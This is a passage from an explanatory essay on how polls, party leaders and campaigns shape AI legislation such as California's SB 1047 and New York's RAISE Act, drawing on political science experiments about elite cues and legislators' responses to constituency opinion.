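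Because the polls don't settle which of these rules to adopt, legislators can easily compromise with industry. They can remove the provision that companies dislike most and still pass a bill with the same popular purpose, as New York legislators did when they dropped outside audits from the RAISE Act. In Cygnal's post-election poll, respondents placed AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Democrats could satisfy these respondents with hearings, fines, a testing law or a limit on data centers.

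### When leaders shape opinion

Politicians also influence voters' opinions. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler had state legislators send constituents letters with randomly chosen contents. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue. Voters often adopted that position, even when the letter gave little justification for it, and they didn't think worse of legislators who had disagreed with them.

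People are most likely to follow their party's politicians on subjects they know little about. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that when an issue divides the parties, people tend to adopt the position of politicians from their own side and pay less attention to the arguments. Something similar may have happened in the September 2024 poll on SB 1047, when Democrats became less likely to side with the bill's supporters after reading that Nancy Pelosi had criticized it. If Democratic leaders make strict liability a party cause in 2027, Republican support for it could fall in the same way.

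Campaigns may also have created some of the concern they seemed to be answering. Opposition to nearby data centers grew between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, while candidates were attacking data centers. The candidates may have been responding to public anger, or their advertisements may have spread it. Rising electricity bills could also have caused both the anger and the attacks.

When a law matches the polls, the polls, or even public opinion, did not necessarily cause it. Legislators may have acted because companies agreed to the bill, or because the legislators already shared the public's view. California's Senate, for example, first passed SB 1047 before anyone had finished a poll on it.

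An experiment can separate these explanations. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, according to *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). This result may differ from Kalla and Porter's because of timing, since the New Mexico legislators received the figures just before they had to vote. AI polls have mostly given legislators national or statewide figures, often from a group lobbying them.
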